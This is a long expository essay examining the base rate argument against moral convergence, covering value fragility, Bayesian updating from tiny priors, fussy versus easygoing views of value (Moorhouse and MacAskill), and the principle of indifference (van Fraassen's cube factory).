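# The base rate argument against moral convergence, and how to reason from very small priors

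## The argument and the terms it uses

The base rate argument concerns how good the distant future is likely to be. Matter can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, and on demanding views of ethics only a vanishingly small share of them would be extremely good. If that share is the right starting point for a forecast, then anyone who expects an extremely good future needs extraordinary evidence. The argument challenges moral convergence, the hopeful belief that civilisations which avoid disaster will in time work out what is good and bring it about.

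The argument is a test case in epistemology for reasoning from very small probabilities. It also bears on a practical choice within longtermism, the ethical view that the long-run effects of what we do now carry great moral weight. If civilisation will reach the good on its own, people who care about the far future should mostly work to ensure its survival. Otherwise, survival matters much less, and influence over future values becomes more important.

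The argument comes from *Should we expect moral convergence?*, a set of unsigned, undated working notes. Their author planned to show them to researchers at the Global Priorities Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, both at Oxford, and warned readers that the thoughts in them were very early and speculative. The notes give the base rate argument only a few lines and its two replies not many more, so assessing the argument mostly means writing out the steps they leave implicit.

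### Moral convergence and its rivals

The notes start from the general convergence hypothesis that, over a sufficiently long time, a wide variety of sufficiently good civilisations will end up with roughly the same preferences and beliefs. Civilisations could all agree on something terrible, so the author adds two narrower hypotheses. Scientific convergence is the hypothesis that civilisations end up with roughly the correct empirical beliefs, and moral convergence is the hypothesis that they end up with roughly the correct preferences. The hopeful picture needs both, because a civilisation with the correct preferences may still build the wrong things if it misunderstands the world.

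A civilisation is "sufficiently good" if, over the next thousand years, it avoids extinction, irrecoverable collapse, and an AI dictatorship or some other very clear case of lock-in (a state that a civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave). It does not have to be just or wise at the outset. A stricter condition would make moral convergence easier to believe but less interesting, since civilisations that already had nearly the right values would need to change little. The author deliberately leaves other terms vague, including "wide variety" and "roughly".

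The phrase "correct preferences" is a placeholder for whatever a reader's own view of ethics counts as getting it right, such as true moral beliefs or the preferences they would want future civilisation to have after ideal reflection. Someone who thinks that moral language expresses attitudes rather than stating facts can substitute the preferences they favour. The author means to exclude only nihilism, the view that nothing is good or bad. Because the term is so broad, the base rate argument can proceed without first settling what moral claims are about. However, an early reader of the notes pointed out a problem with this breadth. Suppose that what is valuable is whatever agents would value under suitably ideal conditions, and that different agents would value different things under those conditions. Value would then be relative to the agent, which is a form of relativism. A future civilisation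 could be right by its own standard and badly wrong by ours, so the question of whether it has the correct preferences would have no answer until somebody specified whose standard applies.

Power convergence is one of several rivals to moral convergence. On both views, civilisations will end up alike, but under power convergence their shared preferences and beliefs will serve something roughly unrelated to the good, such as economic power, technological power or population size. Competition is an obvious way for this to happen. If the societies that care most about growth outgrow the rest, most people will eventually live in societies that care about growth.

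Other rival hypotheses deny that civilisations end up with similar preferences. On the path dependence hypothesis, the preferences a civilisation finally adopts depend significantly on the conditions of its early development. On the random walk hypothesis, they are basically random. The two hypotheses differ over whether the final preferences are predictable, not whether they are caused by earlier conditions. A chaotic process might lead from starting preferences to final ones by strict laws, yet be unpredictable to an observer at the start, and in the notes, that does not count as path dependence. People alive now can foreseeably improve the final result by improving the early conditions if path dependence is true, but not if the final preferences are random. Both hypotheses come in a weak form, about a wide variety of civilisations, and a strong form, about a wide variety of sufficiently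 good ones. Only the strong forms directly contradict moral convergence, since someone who firmly believes in convergence can still accept that a civilisation under permanent dictatorship ends up with whatever preferences its dictator imposes.

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the base rate argument has four premises.

1. Extremely good ways of organising matter are an astronomically small share of all the ways of organising it. (This claim is value fragility.)
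2. That share is our base rate, the probability from which we should start when we ask whether some part of the universe will end up in an extremely good state.
3. Only truly extraordinary evidence can overcome a base rate so small.
4. We have no such evidence.

Therefore we should not expect an extremely good future.

In the notes, the author guesses, without calculating, that the share for value fragility is probably far below one in 100 factorial (the product of every whole number from 1 to 100, about 9 × 10<sup>157</sup>). The author adds that the precise figure hardly matters, which is fair as long as the share is tiny and the remaining premises hold.

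The argument relies on treating the share as a base rate, a step the author introduces with an "if" and does not separately defend. A base rate is usually a frequency within a reference class, the set of cases being counted. A doctor who wonders whether a patient has a rare disease starts from the proportion of similar patients who turn out to have it. Those patients exist and have been examined. Most ways of organising matter have never existed and never will, so a share of them is a different kind of number from the doctor's.

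*Should we expect moral convergence?* omits the fourth premise. In its section of arguments against moral convergence, it goes from value fragility to the need for extraordinary evidence and stops there. Without the fourth premise, the argument only sets a standard of proof. An optimist could accept the argument up to that point and reply that we meet this high standard, because the future will contain intelligent agents who deliberately rearrange matter to suit their aims, and some of them will aim at the good.

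There is also a gap between what the argument concludes and what it set out to oppose. The conclusion concerns outcomes, that is, how matter ends up. Moral convergence concerns preferences. A civilisation could have the correct preferences and fail to satisfy them, because earlier decisions tie its hands or because it has false beliefs about how the world works. In the other direction, an extremely good outcome could come about without convergence, if a single civilisation happened upon the right preferences while all the others missed them. A little probability theory shows what it takes to close the gap. The probability of an extremely good outcome is at least the probability of convergence multiplied by the probability of such an outcome given convergence. Rearranged:

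P(convergence) ≤ P(good outcome) ÷ P(good outcome, given convergence)

Suppose civilisations that converged on the correct preferences would have an even chance of bringing about an extremely good world. Then convergence is at most twice as probable as such a world, so if the world has a probability of one in a billion, convergence has a probability of at most two in a billion. The argument therefore makes moral convergence improbable too, provided that civilisations that want the good have a reasonable chance of achieving it. Someone who thinks that even well-meaning civilisations almost always fail could accept that an extremely good world is very improbable and still believe in convergence.

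The notes give two replies to the argument. The first is that people routinely update from astronomically small priors to confident beliefs, as when they read off the order of a shuffled pack of cards. The second is that the argument proves too much, because if God told us that the universe had ended up optimised for the best thing, we would be far less surprised than a probability of one in 100 factorial implies.

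### Priors, likelihood ratios and bits

The claim that small base rates demand extraordinary evidence is a claim about how evidence works, and Bayes' rule makes it exact. The prior is the probability of a claim before one takes some piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of one in four, for example, is odds of 1 to 3. In odds form the rule is:

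posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a traveller is waiting at an airport carousel for her suitcase, one of 256 from her flight. When the first suitcase appears, before she can make out any details, the odds that it is hers are 1 to 255. Then she sees that it is dark blue, like hers. Suppose one in 16 of the other passengers' suitcases is also dark blue. The colour is then 16 times more probable if the suitcase is hers, so the odds rise to 16 to 255, a probability of about 6 per cent. Next she notices a red ribbon on the handle, like the one she tied to her own. If a stranger's dark blue suitcase has a one in 32 chance of carrying such a ribbon, the odds rise to 512 to 255, a probability of about 67 per cent.

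Bits are a convenient unit for measuring evidence. One bit is a likelihood ratio of two to one, and *n* bits are a ratio of 2<sup>*n*</sup> to one. Multiplying ratios is equivalent to adding bits, so the traveller's four bits from the colour and five from the ribbon add up to nine. Her prior was about eight bits below even odds, so the evidence left her about one bit above even, at roughly two to one.

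Evidence supports a claim only to the extent that it would be less probable if the claim were false, so the numbers depend on what else could explain it. If a tour company had put red ribbons on half of the dark blue suitcases, the ribbon would provide only one bit of evidence, and her odds would be 32 to 255, a probability of about 11 per cent. If every suitcase on the flight had wheels, seeing wheels would provide no evidence.

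A prior of one in 100 factorial lies about 525 bits below even odds. To make an extremely good future as likely as not, evidence would have to be about 10<sup>158</sup> times more probable if such a future is coming than if it is not. In this form, the third premise is hard to dispute as arithmetic, but the meaning of "extraordinary" remains open. The prior fixes the size of the ratio we need, but Bayes' rule does not imply that ratios of that size are hard to obtain. The reply about the shuffled cards relies on this point.

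### Why the answer matters

The notes' author cares about moral convergence because it affects the choice between preventing human extinction and improving the future that survivors would have. If the best outcome requires both survival and convergence, its probability is the probability of survival multiplied by the probability of convergence given survival. Adding one percentage point to the probability of survival then adds 0.01 times the probability of convergence. If that probability is one in a billion, the gain is one in a hundred billion. If it is 50 per cent, the gain is half a percentage point, which is five hundred million times as much. In the second case, the author thinks, it is hard to deny that the best course is to get civilisation into a good enough state and leave the rest to later generations.

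The notes illustrate the low-probability case by comparing two plans for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. Under Plan A, the movement spends most of its resources on reducing extinction risk over the next hundred years. Under Plan B, it keeps reinvesting until it controls a significant proportion of the world's resources, then steers humanity in exactly the right direction. Plan B might be better even if it missed 99 per cent of the opportunities to reduce existential risk. If it had even a one in a million chance of working, it would increase the probability of the best outcome by a hundred thousand times as much as a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival would.

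Plan B assumes that the people steering the future know which direction is right. One early reader objected that if convergence is very unlikely, our own moral views are probably mistaken too, so we are poorly placed to tell what a good future would be. The same reader suggested aiming for a future that goes well in expectation across the moral views one finds plausible. This preserves a reason to work on the quality of the future, but it gives up the confidence in a single correct goal that made Plan B look so powerful.

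The calculation depends on two further assumptions. If the odds of convergence are even, survival should come first only if later generations will manage the rest without help. Suppose survival has a probability of 80 per cent. Eliminating the risk of extinction would then raise the chance of the best outcome by 10 percentage points, while guaranteeing convergence would raise it by 40. Putting survival first therefore also assumes that present efforts can do much more about extinction than about where future values end up.

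The other assumption is that nothing short of the best outcome counts. If an ordinary surviving civilisation, with roughly the wrong preferences, still achieved one per cent of the value of the best one, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth one ten-thousandth of the best outcome, which is ten million times the figure of 10<sup>-11</sup>. A tiny probability of the best future therefore makes survival look nearly worthless only if we also assume that middling futures are nearly worthless.

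The case for working on the quality of the future does not need odds as long as one in a billion, so someone who completely rejects the base rate argument could still accept it. The philosopher William MacAskill later made a similar comparison with far less extreme numbers. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he put the chance of survival at 80 per cent and the value of the future, given survival, at 10 per cent of the best that is feasible. Removing every threat to survival would then gain 2 per cent of the best feasible future, while ensuring that a surviving civilisation reached its full value would gain 72 per cent. Raising the value of the future given survival from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as making survival certain. On these figures, which problem deserves more effort depends largely on which is easier to make progress on.

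Moral convergence would also affect how bad human extinction would be. In an example from the notes, a pandemic kills every human but leaves other mammals alive. Intelligence might then evolve again during the roughly billion years that the Earth remains habitable, and aliens might one day settle the parts of the universe that we could have reached. If civilisations tend towards the correct preferences wherever they start, these successors might do as well as we would have, or better. The same would apply if artificial agents with general powers of reasoning replaced humanity. Without convergence, each of these replacements would look far more like a loss.

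### Bostrom's optimal track

The best-known statement of the hopeful view comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that people acting for the impartial good should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. His term covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. The rule makes most sense if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. To support that picture, Bostrom raised the idea that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track", meaning that they would draw ever closer to it. He offered this as a thought worth considering, not an established result. It combines moral convergence with a claim about outcomes, since it implies that civilisations that start out good enough come to want the right things and also get them.

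*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, quotes the remark and disputes it. The essay takes Bostrom to mean that any civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1 per cent of possible value will go on to achieve something like 90 per cent. It compares this to gravity. An object that comes close enough to a planet falls into orbit or hits the surface, and one that stays far enough away escapes, but none stays suspended in between. Similarly, a civilisation past some ethical threshold would be drawn towards the best kind of society.

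The essay contrasts this with the case of an immortal dictator who holds all the power in the world. The shape of society would depend on what the dictator wanted, and no competitor could force the dictator to act differently. For convergence to hold even here, the dictator would have to discover what is good and then act on it. But the dictator might discover it and not care. If moral knowledge does motivate whoever has it, the dictator could deliberately avoid acquiring it in order to keep his or her existing preferences. However, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* describes surprise at how many people, some of them sceptical of objective moral truth, think that a world under one ruler would still have quite a good chance of a near-best future.

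The essay takes an argument from wealth more seriously. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is *U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*), where *x* is spending on oneself and *y* is spending on moral goods. Suppose also that the gains from *x* shrink as spending grows, while the gains from *y* stay roughly constant. Even people with a weak moral preference will then spend most of their money on moral goods once they are rich enough. If *f*(*x*) is the natural logarithm of *x* and *g*(*y*) is only 0.001*y*, a person stops adding to personal spending at 1,000 units, and someone with a million units spends 99.9 per cent of them on moral goods. Since future people may be immensely rich, nearly all future resources might go to moral ends.

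*Beyond Existential Risk* replies that the argument from wealth shows at most that resources will flow to preferences whose satisfaction keeps growing with spending, and that not all such preferences are moral. Some people want to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. Many may want to be the richest person alive, which they can't all be, however much wealth there is. Moral preferences may also be mistaken, and a sincere and wealthy believer might fill the sky with temples. The argument gives a reason to expect future people to act on their ideals, but it leaves open whether those ideals are correct.

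None of this relies on an astronomically small base rate. The essay's objections are reasons not to be confident that civilisations will converge, but they are compatible with a 1, 10 or 30 per cent chance of convergence. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who call this WAM-convergence (widespread, accurate and motivational convergence on what is good), likewise describe it only as "pretty unlikely". *Beyond Existential Risk* even rejects as spurious an inference similar to the second premise of the base rate argument. It accepts that almost all possible uses of matter and energy probably have no value, but denies that almost all likely uses therefore have none.

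## How small the set of extremely good outcomes is

The idea behind the first premise predates the notes, which list *Value is Fragile* (2009) as related reading. In that essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality in detail. He imagined removing one component of human values and asked what a very powerful mind would do with the rest.

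A mind that lacked only our dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted the feelings humans enjoy, but did not care whether they were about anything real, would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that valued everything we do except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this is possible. He concludes that losing some single components of human values would destroy nearly all the value of the future, though losing others would not.

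Yudkowsky thinks a good future could be very different from the present. He would welcome a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures and projects he could not understand. There may therefore be an enormous number of good futures, but he claims they are a small fraction of all possible futures.

The three cases are only illustrations. Yudkowsky says a full defence would draw on about 75 per cent of what he had posted on the blog Overcoming Bias. Readers who share his reactions to the cases have reason to think that some components of value are indispensable, but the cases do not show how many. Each case also depends on a mind that pursues flawed goals with complete success and no opposition.

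*On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile while someone is defining them but fairly robust once the definition is complete. Let *U* measure everything humans value, and let *W* be some foreign goal that can contribute at most one unit. An agent that maximises *U* + *W* will end up at most one unit short of the best possible score on *U*, which is a small loss if *U* can run into the thousands. Leaving something out of *U*, however, might do a great deal of harm. A reply to the post doubts this, because things that nobody aims at can still turn up in large quantities, as carbon dioxide does in a modern economy. Autonomy might survive because it is useful, even in a world that did not value it for its own sake.

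### How quickly requirements add up

Suppose an outcome is extremely good only if *k* independent yes-or-no features all turn out right, and each feature is right in half of the possible outcomes. The share of outcomes that are extremely good is then 2<sup>-*k*</sup>. That share is one in 1,024 with 10 features, about one in 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> with 100, and about one in 10<sup>301</sup> with 1,000.

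*Should we expect moral convergence?* uses a benchmark of one in 100 factorial, or about one in 10<sup>158</sup>. Reaching a probability that small takes 525 features. A hundred fall far short, and a thousand overshoot it by 143 orders of magnitude.

Hundreds of requirements is not an unusually large number, since even a short description can contain that many bits. According to *Complexity of value*, a wiki entry that Yudkowsky last edited in 2016, writing out preferences for an AI that would do the right things without learning more from humans would take a large amount of data. If an adequate description takes *k* bits, a random string of *k* bits has a one in 2<sup>*k*</sup> chance of matching it. A thousand bits is 125 characters of plain text, about the length of a sentence. Other strings might do equally well, which would raise the share, but it would still be easy to believe that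 acceptable preferences are a minute fraction of all possible preferences. A human civilisation would not be choosing at random, however, because its members already carry much of the data in their heads.

The count is also very sensitive to its assumptions. If each feature had a 90 per cent chance of being right, instead of 50, a hundred features would all be right in about one case in 38,000. At 99 per cent, they would all be right more than a third of the time. The assumption that the features are independent matters just as much. If the hundred features came in ten bundles, each with a 50 per cent chance of being entirely right and otherwise entirely wrong, the share would be one in 1,024, the same as for ten independent features.

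### Moral catastrophes and multiplied factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) reach a conclusion similar to Yudkowsky's with a different argument in *No Easy Eutopia*. They call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best that humanity could feasibly achieve, and a eutopia, or near-best future, if it is at least 90 per cent as good. They ask how many futures would be mostly great if humanity survived but nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes. Their companion essay, *Convergence and Compromise*, considers whether people would make that effort.

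Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that since the beginning of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishments and rigid social ranks, and often even the victims did not see that these arrangements were wrong. People with many different moral views judge the present just as harshly, though for incompatible reasons. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and people with a cosmopolitan outlook point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. Tens of billions of farmed animals live miserable lives each year, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think this suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. If severe flaws are this common, and the people who live with them often fail to notice, a future without any would be surprising.

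This record comes from actual societies, so it is evidence about what is likely, not just what is possible. But all those societies were poor compared with what an advanced civilisation could be, and abundance might remove some flaws even if people's values stayed the same. For instance, cheap meat substitutes could end factory farming. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this possibility, so they look for errors that wealth would not fix.

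A rich society might, for example, choose the wrong population size. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the best future might contain vast numbers of beings with fairly modest lives, and a small population of superbly happy people would miss almost all the value available. On critical-level views, which count a life as an improvement only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, the large population could be the one that misses almost all the value. The society might also fill space with machines in a state of constant bliss. That would be extremely good if wellbeing consists of pleasant experience, but if wellbeing also requires friendship and knowledge, nearly everything of value would be missing. The society could also lose most of the value by caring too little about the future. If it gave each year 2 per cent less weight than the year before, everything after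 the first 500 years would get about one 24,000th of the total weight, and the society might use up most of its resources before then. Most of these choices have no option that every reasonable moral view would accept.

*Should we expect moral convergence?* gives a similar example with two closely related theories. Suppose it takes slightly more resources to join experiences into one continuing person. A universe optimised for total utilitarianism would then consist of separate moments of experience, each effectively a very short life. A critical-level utilitarian could regard that universe as astronomically bad, because each moment might contain too little wellbeing to pass the theory's threshold.

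Moorhouse and MacAskill treat value as a product of factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, to show how one flaw can spoil an otherwise excellent future. Their toy model has five independent factors, each equally likely to take any score between 0 and 1. The average score is 0.5, but the expected product is only about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, compared with 0.48 for one at the 99.9th percentile, which represents the best feasible future. One low score can make the product small even when the average is high. In their example with six factors, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

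Under these assumptions, about 1.5 per cent of futures, or one in 65, would be mostly great. That share is small, but six bits of evidence would be enough to raise the probability of a mostly great future to roughly even odds. The figure depends on how the factors combine, as the table shows for five factors.

| How the factors combine | Value at the 99.9th percentile | Share of futures worth at least half of that |
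|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Multiplied, perfectly correlated | 0.995 | 13% |
| Averaged, independent | 0.87 | 69% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill give examples to support multiplying the factors. A future of happy and free clones, or of very diverse engineered drones, could fall far short of the ideal. They also think a person whose life goes well in every respect except for severe depression or chronic pain may be closer to median wellbeing than to the best. Anyone who thinks such a person still has most of what makes a life good should prefer something nearer the last row of the table. Real factors are also probably somewhat correlated, because a society that reasons well about one moral question is likely to reason well about others.

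The number of factors affects what we should do. Commenting on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay that MacAskill and Moorhouse posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Carl Shulman argued that if the value of the future is a product of very many factors, society will still get plenty of them wrong whatever we improve. We might raise the future from 10<sup>-10</sup> to 10<sup>-9</sup> of the best possible, whereas preventing a disaster in a world that would otherwise reach the best future could preserve nearly all of the possible value. MacAskill replied that this holds for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five, and that efforts to improve the future may achieve most if the number is small. His case for working on the quality of the future therefore fits much better with a moderately small target than with the astronomically small one in the notes.

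### Fussy and easygoing views

The number of likely futures that come close to the best depends on how one measures value. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure it by comparing futures to gambles. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. Any other future has the value *p* if it is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. A mostly-great future has a value of at least 0.5, so it is at least as good as an even gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. A moral view is fussy if few likely futures are mostly great according to it, and easygoing if many are. They suggest a share below 1 per cent as a rough threshold for fussiness.

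This way of measuring value supports an attractive opening argument for the easygoing view. In what Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they please. War has ended, the natural world has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that intuition strongly favours having this utopia for certain over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction within a few hundred years. If that intuition is right, common-sense utopia is worth more than a tenth of the best feasible future. Someone who would refuse the gamble even with a 90 per cent chance of the best future must regard the utopia as near-best already, so abundance and freedom might be almost all that a near-best future requires.

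On linear views, value is unbounded and grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, so a second galaxy of happy people adds as much as the first. We could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so if an ideal society filled the Milky Way and nobody put the other galaxies to good use, it would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. On these views, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, suggests that the step from today's world to common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the step from there to the best futures.

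On a linear view, scale alone would not be enough for an extremely good outcome, because some uses of matter may produce much more value than others. Moorhouse and MacAskill point to reports of extraordinary experiences, including Bertrand Russell's remark that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In a survey they cite, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about the best use of a galaxy, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that Russell was exaggerating. Still, if one unusual state of matter supported experiences a hundred times better than any other, a civilisation that never found it could miss 99 per cent of the value available.

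A future near zero on this scale, with only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value, can still be good. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned against treating such futures as barren. Their joy and freedom would be real, and could far exceed all the good humanity has achieved so far.

Putting an upper limit on value is the obvious way to make an ethical view more easygoing, but it may not work if the limit applies to the whole universe. For example, the function *f*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*) rises towards 1 without reaching it. One unit of good things gives a value of 0.5 and two units give 0.67, so the second unit adds only a third as much as the first. But if alien civilisations already supply a million units, the second unit that humanity adds is worth about 99.9998 per cent as much as the first. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that such a view is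 just as fussy as a linear one, because it behaves like one in practice.

An easygoing view must instead set a low limit on the difference that humanity makes. Even then, much depends on how it handles bad things. Let *g* be the amount of good and *b* the amount of bad, in units that cancel each other exactly, and let *f* be the function that applies the limit. Separate aggregation applies *f* to each amount and then subtracts, giving *f*(*g*) − *f*(*b*), while joint aggregation subtracts first, giving *f*(*g* − *b*). A future with ten units of good and one of bad is worth about 0.41 under separate aggregation but 0.90 under joint aggregation. A future with five units of good and nothing bad is worth 0.83 under both, so it ranks above the first future under separate aggregation and below it under joint aggregation.

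Separate aggregation is extremely fussy about bad things. Suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star has a value of 0.5, and that humanity settles all of the roughly 10<sup>22</sup> stars it could reach. If everything is good except for one star's worth of bad, or about one part in 10<sup>22</sup>, the good is worth almost exactly 1 and the bad takes away 0.5, so the total falls just short of mostly great.

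Joint aggregation is easygoing, since a future with a significant fraction of bad things can still come close to the limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that a tiny change can then make a very large difference to a future's value. If a million galaxies of bad lives exactly cancel a million galaxies of good ones, the total is zero, as it would be after extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around one star would make that future mostly great. They also object that views about the difference humanity makes can prefer one gamble even when another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value. And if there is no comparable limit on how bad a future can be, a small chance of a horrible future may outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, so such views tend to favour human extinction.

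In a comment on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, OscarD proposed a version of joint aggregation that avoids the tipping problem. It multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that grows more and more slowly. Adding one happy galaxy to countless others barely changes either number, so it cannot turn a worthless future into a great one. MacAskill agreed that this avoids tipping and noted that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view. But he replied that the new version still has to concern the difference humanity makes, and still probably favours near-term extinction. OscarD accepted that these were important weaknesses, but pointed out that one of the main objections to joint aggregation no longer applied.

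The dispute is over which uncomfortable implications are easier to accept. Easygoing views have strange consequences for mixtures of good and bad, and linear views prefer a gamble that almost certainly ends in extinction to a guaranteed paradise. Someone who is unsure might average across views. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a person who gives equal credence to three views: an unbounded view on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, and two bounded views on which it is worth 0.8. The average is about 0.53, which would make the utopia mostly great.

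Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that this average depends on an arbitrary choice to treat the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was far larger than they had thought. On this method, that discovery would have cut the weight of the unbounded view in ordinary decisions to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd. The methods that Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible give unbounded views more influence over choices between good futures, but they call such comparisons "very thorny" and do not press a strong conclusion.

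### Three denominators

The share of outcomes that are extremely good depends on whether one counts all the ways of arranging matter, only the arrangements a civilisation could bring about, or only the futures that are at all likely.

Value fragility, as the notes define it, is the claim that extremely good outcomes are a tiny share of all the ways of arranging matter. This is almost certainly true, and the choice between fussy and easygoing views hardly affects it. A hundred books can be ordered on a shelf in 100 factorial ways. The Earth's atoms, of which there are about 10<sup>50</sup>, can be arranged in far more ways, and nearly every arrangement would be lifeless gas or rubble. Common-sense utopia is an astronomically small share of this total, and so is a planet with one contented mouse on it. Extremely bad worlds are also vanishingly rare, because suffering requires highly organised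 matter too.

The set of outcomes a civilisation could bring about excludes, for example, any arrangement of galaxies it could never reach. This set is still enormous and mostly worthless, since very advanced technology could turn a planet into gravel as easily as into cities. The set of likely futures is much smaller. People want homes and have little use for planets of gravel, so a civilisation is far more likely to build cities.

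Some invented numbers show how far apart the three shares can be. Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no features describe an arrangement of matter, and an extremely good outcome needs all of them right. Then about one in 10<sup>301</sup> of all arrangements is extremely good. If every arrangement a civilisation could reach has 300 of these features right, the share rises to one in 2<sup>700</sup>, or about one in 5 × 10<sup>210</sup>. If ordinary desires for food, safety and company would lead almost any surviving civilisation to get another 690 right, only ten remain in doubt, and the share among likely futures would be one in 1,024.

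Moorhouse and MacAskill are concerned with likely futures. Their threshold for a fussy view, a share of 1 per cent, is less than seven bits from even odds, whereas one in 100 factorial is about 525 bits away. Their standard for a good outcome also depends on what is likely. They define a best feasible future as one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of a well-informed forecast, so about one future in 10,000 on that forecast meets the standard. If the very best arrangements of matter had a probability of one in 10<sup>158</sup>, the standard would be far below them. The share that determines whether a view is fussy could be smaller than one in 10,000, because it leaves out futures in which people try unusually hard to do what is best. But nothing in *No Easy Eutopia* supports a figure like the one in the notes.

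Moorhouse and MacAskill do rely on a count of possibilities at one point. They argue that few uses of resources come close to the most efficient one, because future beings could do an astronomical range of things, and they add that the vast majority of possible uses have essentially no value. This is a claim about what a civilisation could bring about, and *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the inference from possible uses to likely ones.

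Estimating what share of likely futures would be extremely good requires forecasting the distant future, and such forecasts are easy to dispute. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls MacAskill's overall argument "surprisingly robust", but says it often includes too much speculation about how the future will go. Counting every arrangement of matter avoids that speculation, but only by ignoring everything that makes some arrangements more likely than others.

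## Whether a share of possibilities is a probability

The second premise of the base rate argument turns a count of arrangements into a starting probability. In the classic account of this step, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace defined the probability of an event as the number of cases in which it happens divided by the total number of possible cases, provided we are equally undecided about every case. The economist John Maynard Keynes later named the underlying rule the principle of indifference. It gives possibilities the same probability whenever no evidence favours one over another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains. If the principle applies to arrangements of matter, the second premise follows, because every arrangement gets the same probability and the extremely good ones together get a probability equal to their share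 of all arrangements.

The principle is hard to do without. If someone hides a prize behind one of three doors and gives no hints, each door surely has a probability of one in three. In *Simplicity and indifference*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a murder that only the gardener, the butler or the cook could have committed. A detective with no further evidence would be wrong to feel confident that the gardener did it, and Schwarz asks what rule the detective would be breaking if not this principle.

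### When equal shares mean equal chances

In many familiar cases, equal probabilities also have a physical explanation. In *Problems for Probability*, the philosopher of science John Norton points out that each face of a die has an equal chance because we make dice perfect cubes and roll them vigorously. *An empirical approach to symmetry and probability* concludes more generally that predictions based on symmetry succeed for empirical reasons, and that symmetry alone need never dictate our probabilities, even our initial ones.

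In *Indifference*, a chapter of *Laws and Symmetry*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1989) describes a marksman so poor that, wherever he aims, his bullets are as likely to land in one part of the target as in any other part of the same size. If the bullseye covers 1 per cent of the target, it will receive about 1 per cent of the bullets that land on the target. A skilled marksman might put most of his bullets in the same bullseye, so for him the bullseye's share of the target does not give the probability of a hit.

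A real case comes from an essay that the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli wrote in the eighteenth century for a prize from the Academy of Sciences in Paris. The six planets then known all orbit within 7.5 degrees of the plane of the sun's equator. An orbit could tilt by up to 90 degrees, so Bernoulli gave each planet a one in 12 chance of orbiting that close to the plane. Multiplying the six chances together gives about three in ten million. This was the probability of the planets' arrangement if only chance were at work, and it was small enough to count heavily against that hypothesis. Bernoulli took it as a reason to reject chance as the explanation.

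Van Fraassen finds an ambiguity in calculations of this kind. The probabilities might be correct for someone who knows nothing about the physical situation, or correct only given the substantial assumption that no cause favours some outcomes over others. The base rate argument has the same ambiguity. If it relies on the assumption, the share of extremely good arrangements may well be the probability of an extremely good future in a world where nothing favours any arrangement over any other, but we do not live in such a world. If the share is supposed to express complete ignorance, the argument works only if ignorance picks out one set of equally probable cases.

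### The cube factory

Van Fraassen uses an example to show that ignorance does not do this. A factory makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 cm long. Edges of 1 cm or less make up half of that range, so the principle of indifference gives a probability of one in two that a cube's edge is no longer than 1 cm. But a cube with a 1 cm edge has faces of 1 square centimetre, and faces can be up to 4 square centimetres, so indifference about area gives one in four for the same event. Such a cube has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre, and volumes can be up to 8, so indifference about volume gives one in eight.

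All three calculations concern the same cubes, and someone who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason to prefer any one of them. Equal ranges of length correspond to unequal ranges of volume, so no one can consistently assign equal probabilities to equal ranges of both.

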